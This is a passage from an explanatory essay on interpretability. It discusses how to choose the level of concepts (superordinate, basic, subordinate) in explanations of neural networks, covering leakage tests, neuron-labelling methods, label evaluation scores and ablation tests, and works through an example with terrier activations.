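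Wang and Paschke mainly wanted to reduce leakage, in which a model uses information in the concept scores that is unrelated to the concepts' meanings. CLIP's score for how well a phrase matches a picture contains some information about the picture, even if the phrase is irrelevant. With enough phrases, a classifier can combine these scores into an accurate prediction. To measure leakage, they replaced the concepts with random phrases from a dictionary.

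| Model | Accuracy, relevant concepts | Accuracy, random phrases | Relevant concepts used per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, flat | 90.9% | 89.2% | 58 |
| CIFAR-10, tree | 91.6% | 76.5% | 7 |
| Birds, flat | 65.1% | 52.2% | 358 |
| Birds, tree | 65.7% | 47.1% | 109 |

On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the flat model was almost as accurate with random phrases as with relevant concepts. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on the meaning of its concepts, whatever their level. The tree reduced this problem but did not remove it, because its accuracy with random phrases was still above the 10 percent expected from guessing. Running the same test on HIL-CBM would show whether the meaning of its upper concepts contributes to its accuracy.

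How the tree groups classes also matters, especially when the classes are similar. In a separate comparison, a tree with randomly grouped classes scored 1.4 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 5.4 points lower on birds. Deeper trees gave longer explanations but lower accuracy when the total number of concepts stayed the same, because each branching point had fewer concepts and errors accumulated along the path. Wang and Paschke therefore treat the amount of pruning as a setting to tune, and their main experiments used trees with four branching points. The levels a user sees depend on the pruning and on which pictures CLIP represents as similar, not on the names people would choose.

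## Choosing the level of a concept for an explanation

The concepts in an explanation have to meet two separate requirements. The explanation is understandable if its readers can recognize and use the concepts, and faithful if the network's output depends on them.

### The case for "dog" and the first objection

Basic-level words are a good starting point for an explanation because readers already know them. People in Rosch's free-naming experiment used them for almost every picture. Each word also applies often and still allows many predictions, a combination that category utility measures. An explanation also needs fewer basic-level words than more specific ones, since Wang and Cottrell's 308 basic categories covered all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

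These reasons all concern the reader, and they would hold even if the network had no category for dogs. They support using "dog" because readers understand it, but they are not evidence that the word describes the network faithfully.

A network may also group things in a way that matches no level of a human hierarchy. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang et al., 2024) describes a picture for which a small classifier divided its probability among "shark", "whale" and "dolphin". The paper's hierarchy for the dataset puts sharks with fish, and whales and dolphins with aquatic mammals. The classifier's pictures were tiny, and all three animals look alike at that size, so it may have learned a category like "large sea animal", which the hierarchy does not contain at any level.

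Familiar words can also be poor explanations because a network may recognize the concepts they name less well than the answer they are meant to explain. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, examined a method that explained the answer "bathroom" by the concepts toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. They trained simple classifiers to recognize each concept from a network's activations. On a score that adjusts for how common each thing is, "bathroom" reached 43.3, "toilet" 39.9 and "shower" only 18.8. If a network recognizes bathrooms better than showers, it probably does not identify the room by first finding the shower. This evidence is only suggestive, because a network could still combine several weak clues.

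### Experts and contrasts

Experts often want a narrower word than the default. Tanaka and Taylor's birdwatchers usually said "robin" where other people would say "bird". Medical coders work with diagnoses as specific as frontal sinusitis. The standard classification places it under respiratory infections, but an explanation that used only the broader term would be of little use to them.

The right level also depends on what the reader is comparing. Someone who asks "why a chickadee and not a sparrow?" learns nothing from "because it is a bird", which is true of both. "Because it is a chickadee" only repeats the network's answer. A useful explanation is a feature that affected the network's choice and that chickadees have but sparrows lack, such as a black cap with white cheeks. If the question is "why a chickadee and not a squirrel?", "because it is a bird" is a good explanation.

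*Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions* (Dale and Reiter, 1995) gives an algorithm that computers can use to describe an object so that a listener can pick it out from others. The algorithm starts with the basic-level word and switches to a narrower one only if that rules out more of the other objects. In the paper's example, the target is a small black chihuahua, and the other animals are a large white chihuahua and a small black Siamese cat. "Chihuahua" rules out only the cat, which "dog" already does, so the algorithm keeps "dog" and adds a colour to give "the black dog". If the white dog were a poodle, "chihuahua" would rule out both animals and the algorithm would choose it.

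The algorithm also takes the listener into account. The basic level can differ from one user to another, and the algorithm uses "chihuahua" only for someone who can tell the breeds apart. An easily visible property can work better than a precise name. In Dale and Reiter's transcript of two people assembling garden furniture, one often had to explain to the other that the "lag screw" in the instructions meant the long screw.

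People choose names in a similar way. In an experiment in *When redundancy is useful* (2019), participants typed messages to identify one object among several. They used a subordinate name such as "dalmatian" more often when another dog was present, and somewhat more often when another kind of animal was present, although "dog" would then have been enough. They mostly avoided "animal" even when it would have identified the object. Participants favored shorter subordinate names but not more common ones, possibly because they were typing rather than speaking.

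The basic level works well as a starting point for wording, provided the writer switches to a more general or more specific term when the reader or the question requires it. No rule for choosing words can show whether the network used the chosen concept.

### How many concepts readers can use

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how people cope with longer explanations. They recruited 125 people online and showed them pictures, each with explanations for four possible answers. Each explanation was a list of concepts with positive or negative weights. Participants marked the concepts they saw in the picture, and the program added up the weights to find the best-supported answer. A separate group saw ten example pictures for each answer instead of concepts.

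| Explanation | Median time per picture | Concepts recognized | Model's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

The researchers used only pictures for which the explanation gave the model's answer when every concept was marked correctly, so perfect recognition would have produced 100 percent in the last column. People using the explanation still reached the wrong answer more than a third of the time, because they missed concepts that were in the picture.

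When Ramaswamy and colleagues showed participants how much accuracy each length of explanation would give, 82 percent preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6 percent preferred 64. The researchers conclude that explanations should use no more than 32. They base that limit mainly on preferences; predictions were about equally good with 8 concepts as with 32, so performance alone would support a much shorter list. Most participants knew little about machine learning, and the researchers note that developers might accept more complexity in return for accuracy.

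The most direct evidence on how specific a description should be comes from Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*. They described features of a language model either in ordinary English or in a compact notation with three degrees of breadth: an exact string, any form of a word, or any word in a field of meaning such as colours. They gave 24 AI experts a description and asked for three phrases that would activate the feature and one near miss that would not. For nine of 12 features, participants did at least as well with the notation as with English.

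Extra detail misled some participants. One feature fired on variants of "expected to", but its English description included the detail that the phrase indicates predictions about the future. One participant therefore offered, as a near miss, a sentence that only quoted the phrase, and the feature fired strongly on it. Short descriptions could also mislead people. Another feature fired on days of the week inside full sentences, but many people who saw only "days of the week" in the notation typed a single word such as "Monday", which barely activated it.

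In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) gave 481 people a picture-matching task that used no words. Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated either a single neuron in an image classifier or a direction found by dictionary learning, along with nine contrasting pictures, and chose which of two new pictures belonged with the first nine. They did better with directions than with neurons, particularly in deeper layers. The task measures whether people can spot a common pattern, but not whether they would describe it at the right level. Someone who sees "animals" where the network responds to dogs will still choose correctly if the other picture shows a car. The researchers found a semantic confound in earlier versions of the task and added a control for it.

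Neither these experiments nor the HIL-CBM user study compared superordinate, basic and subordinate words for the same thing. The evidence supports short and exact explanations more clearly than it supports basic-level ones.

### Where the labels for neurons come from

Many explanations begin with a label for one neuron, such as "responds to dogs". The labeling method largely determines how broad the label is.

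Network Dissection (Bau et al., 2017) uses pictures in which people have outlined and named the objects and parts. It matches each neuron to the named concept whose outlined regions overlap most with the regions that activate the neuron. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, points out that the best match from a fixed list may be wrong because the list may not include the right concept. Having people look at the active regions does not fully solve this, since a network may respond to "a shiny tube with horizontal bars" where a person sees a plane.

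Ramaswamy and colleagues showed that a neuron's label can depend heavily on the list of concepts. They labelled 123 neurons in the same network twice, using pictures from two datasets, and 60 of the neurons received very different labels. One was labelled "pool table" with the first dataset and "horse" with the second. Other labels changed mainly in breadth. Two neurons were labelled "plant" with one dataset and "potted plant" with the other.

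Wang, Lee and Qi (2022), in *HINT*, took concepts at several levels of the WordNet hierarchy and located the activations most responsible for each one. They then trained a classifier to recognize each concept from those activations and calculated how much each neuron contributed, alone and in combination with others. In an image classifier trained only on narrow ImageNet labels, neuron 445 contributed most to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", and also contributed to "canine". They conclude that the neuron captures both general and specific features. But nearly a third of the animal classes in ImageNet are dogs, so a neuron that responded only to dogs would also help to recognize animals, mammals and carnivores. A large contribution at several levels therefore does not show which level the neuron represents.

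More recent methods let the user choose the level of the concepts. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) describes the same neuron in a bird classifier at two levels, by the species and colours of whole birds and by parts of birds. An explanation that combined both levels had the highest score.

When a language model writes the labels, its instructions can set their level. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) shows Claude Opus 4.5 the 25 products that most activate a neuron and instructs it to give a "BROAD label", such as "Jewelry". The model writes a narrower label only if the broad one resembles an earlier label. Two neurons that respond to the same products could therefore get labels at different levels because the model labelled one before the other. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) instructs the model to "be specific"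 and shows it at most five examples. If all five happen to show terriers, the label may be "terriers" even for a neuron that responds to every dog.

Labels can also leave out the concept entirely. Deng and colleagues collected the features that affected a model's answers about Spain, and none of their published descriptions mentioned Spain.

### Detecting labels that are too broad or too narrow

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) use an example in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* to show why common scores miss these errors. In their example, a neuron fires on pets. The test pictures show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, so the neuron fires on the two dogs and the cat.

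| Label | Active pictures that fit the label | Pictures fitting the label that are active | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The overlap is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either. It is the only score on which "pet" ranks above every other label. "Animal" has a perfect score in the first column, and "dog" and "cat" have perfect scores in the second.

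Cue validity and category validity failed to single out the basic level for the same reason. If the neuron's firing counts as a feature, the first column of this table is its cue validity and the second is its category validity.

People who judge a label only by a neuron's most active inputs are using the first column. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by damaging correct labels. They made a label too narrow by removing half of the cases it covered, or too broad by adding as many wrong cases as it had right ones. A good score should fall in both tests, but only five reliably did: overlap, F1, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. The results were essentially the same when they used real broader categories instead of random extra cases.

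Most of the failures occur because neurons fire rarely. Suppose a neuron fires on 10 of 10,000 pictures, and its label covers those 10 and 10 others. The label is twice as broad as it should be, which lowers accuracy only to about 99.9 percent but lowers the overlap to 0.5.

The choice of test cases matters as much as the choice of score. A common shortcut is to take half the cases from the neuron's most active inputs and the rest at random. Correlation detected the broadened label for nearly every neuron with ordinary sampling, but for only 60 percent with the shortcut. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* uses F1, one of the five reliable scores, but tests its labels against random negatives. For a neuron that responds to terriers, few random pictures would show another breed, so "dog" could score nearly as well as "terrier", a weakness that Rosch's verification test shared.

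Boggust, Ren and colleagues also explain two complementary ways a language model can test a label. If it writes new examples from the label and most of them don't activate the feature, the label is probably too broad. If it uses the label to sort existing examples and misses many that activate the feature, the label is probably too narrow.

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) adds a check for labels that describe a meaning when the feature responds to particular words. It takes features whose labels describe a topic and measures their miss rate, which is how often they fail to fire when a sentence is reworded, translated or written in another script. A feature labelled "dogs" that fires only on English text would have a high miss rate.

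Better tests used to be too expensive to run with people because raters would have to judge thousands of inputs on which a neuron does not activate. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reduces the estimated cost of one large study from $108,000 to $720 by choosing more informative inputs and combining several people's ratings more efficiently.

### Finding the level a network uses

An accurate label describes when a neuron fires, but not how its firing affects the output. A researcher can combine three kinds of test to find out which level of a concept a network uses.

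1. Train a simple classifier, or probe, on the activations for one contrast at each level, such as animals against vehicles, dogs against birds, and terriers against spaniels.
2. Repeat this with random groupings of the same size, the control that Malashin and colleagues used for image classifiers. A real category should be easier to recognize than a random one.
3. Remove or strengthen the direction for each level in the activations and record which answers become more likely. Do the same with directions for random groupings.

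In Deng and colleagues' work on countries, the last test indicates what each component contributes to the model's answer. Before any change, the model gave "Beijing" as the capital of China with 97 percent probability. When they switched off the component for China, its top answers became Madrid, Warsaw and Rome, which are capitals of other countries. When they switched off the component for capitals instead, "China" and "Shanghai" became more likely.

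A quick preliminary check is also possible using only the model's outputs. In *Abstraction Alignment*, Boggust and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the classes in each broader category and measure how much this reduces the model's uncertainty. If a model gives three kinds of tree 60, 20 and 20 percent, its uncertainty is 1.37 bits between classes but zero between broader categories, since all three are trees. If the three classes belong to different broader categories, the full 1.37 bits remain. Merging classes can never increase uncertainty, so this check also needs random groupings for comparison.

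#### An illustration with one picture of a terrier

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Network A represents a picture by three coordinates: animal or vehicle, dog or bird, and terrier or spaniel. A picture of a terrier has the activations (2, 2, 1). The network scores four answers as follows.

- Terrier: 2 + 2 + 1 = 5
- Spaniel: 2 + 2 − 1 = 3
- Robin: 2 − 2 = 0
- Ferry: −2

These scores give "terrier" a probability of 87 percent. Its lead over each rival comes from different coordinates:

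| Rival answer | Lead of "terrier" | From the animal coordinate | From the dog coordinate | From the terrier coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniel | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Robin | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Ferry | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Setting the terrier coordinate to zero leaves "terrier" and "spaniel" tied at just under 50 percent each. Setting the dog coordinate to zero instead raises "robin" from less than 1 percent to 24 percent. So "because it is a dog" is a largely faithful explanation of why the model chooses "terrier" over "robin", but it doesn't explain why the model chooses "terrier" over "spaniel".

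Network B has a separate coordinate for each of the four answers and none for dogs in general. The same picture produces the activations (5, 0, 0, 0), and "terrier" again leads "robin" by 5. Probing cannot distinguish the two networks here, because in both, a probe can perfectly separate terriers and spaniels from robins, but it can also separate a meaningless group, terriers and ferries, from robins.

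To test for a dog category, the researcher subtracts the average activations of robins from those of terriers and spaniels, then removes the resulting direction from the picture's activations. The control replaces spaniels with ferries. Suppose that in network A, typical spaniels are at (2, 2, −1), robins at (2, −2, 0) and ferries at (−2, 0, 0). In network B, each kind has a 5 on its own coordinate.

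| Lead of "terrier" over "robin" | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 5 | 5 |
| After removing the dog direction | 1 | 2.5 |
| After removing the random direction | 3.8 | 2.5 |

In network B, removing the dog direction halves the lead, but so does removing the direction for a random grouping, so the result is not evidence for a dog category. In network A, removing the dog direction has a far larger effect than removing the random one.

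Real networks are messier, so a researcher would need many pictures, several layers and many random groupings. A change that has no effect is weak evidence that the network lacks a concept. Deng and colleagues could represent a country with one component, but they had to combine several for translations and verbs before the answers changed sensibly. In sparse autoencoders, absorption can also hide a broad feature's role.

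An explanation can include only what the tests support, but its wording depends on the reader. If a reader who doesn't know the breeds asks why network A didn't choose "spaniel", the explanation may need to mention a wiry coat, as long as a further test shows that the coat affects the score. For network B, "dog" is still a convenient summary of the pictures it labels "terrier" or "spaniel". But it would be false to say that the network chose "terrier" over "robin" because it recognized a dog, even though that explanation is just as easy to understand.
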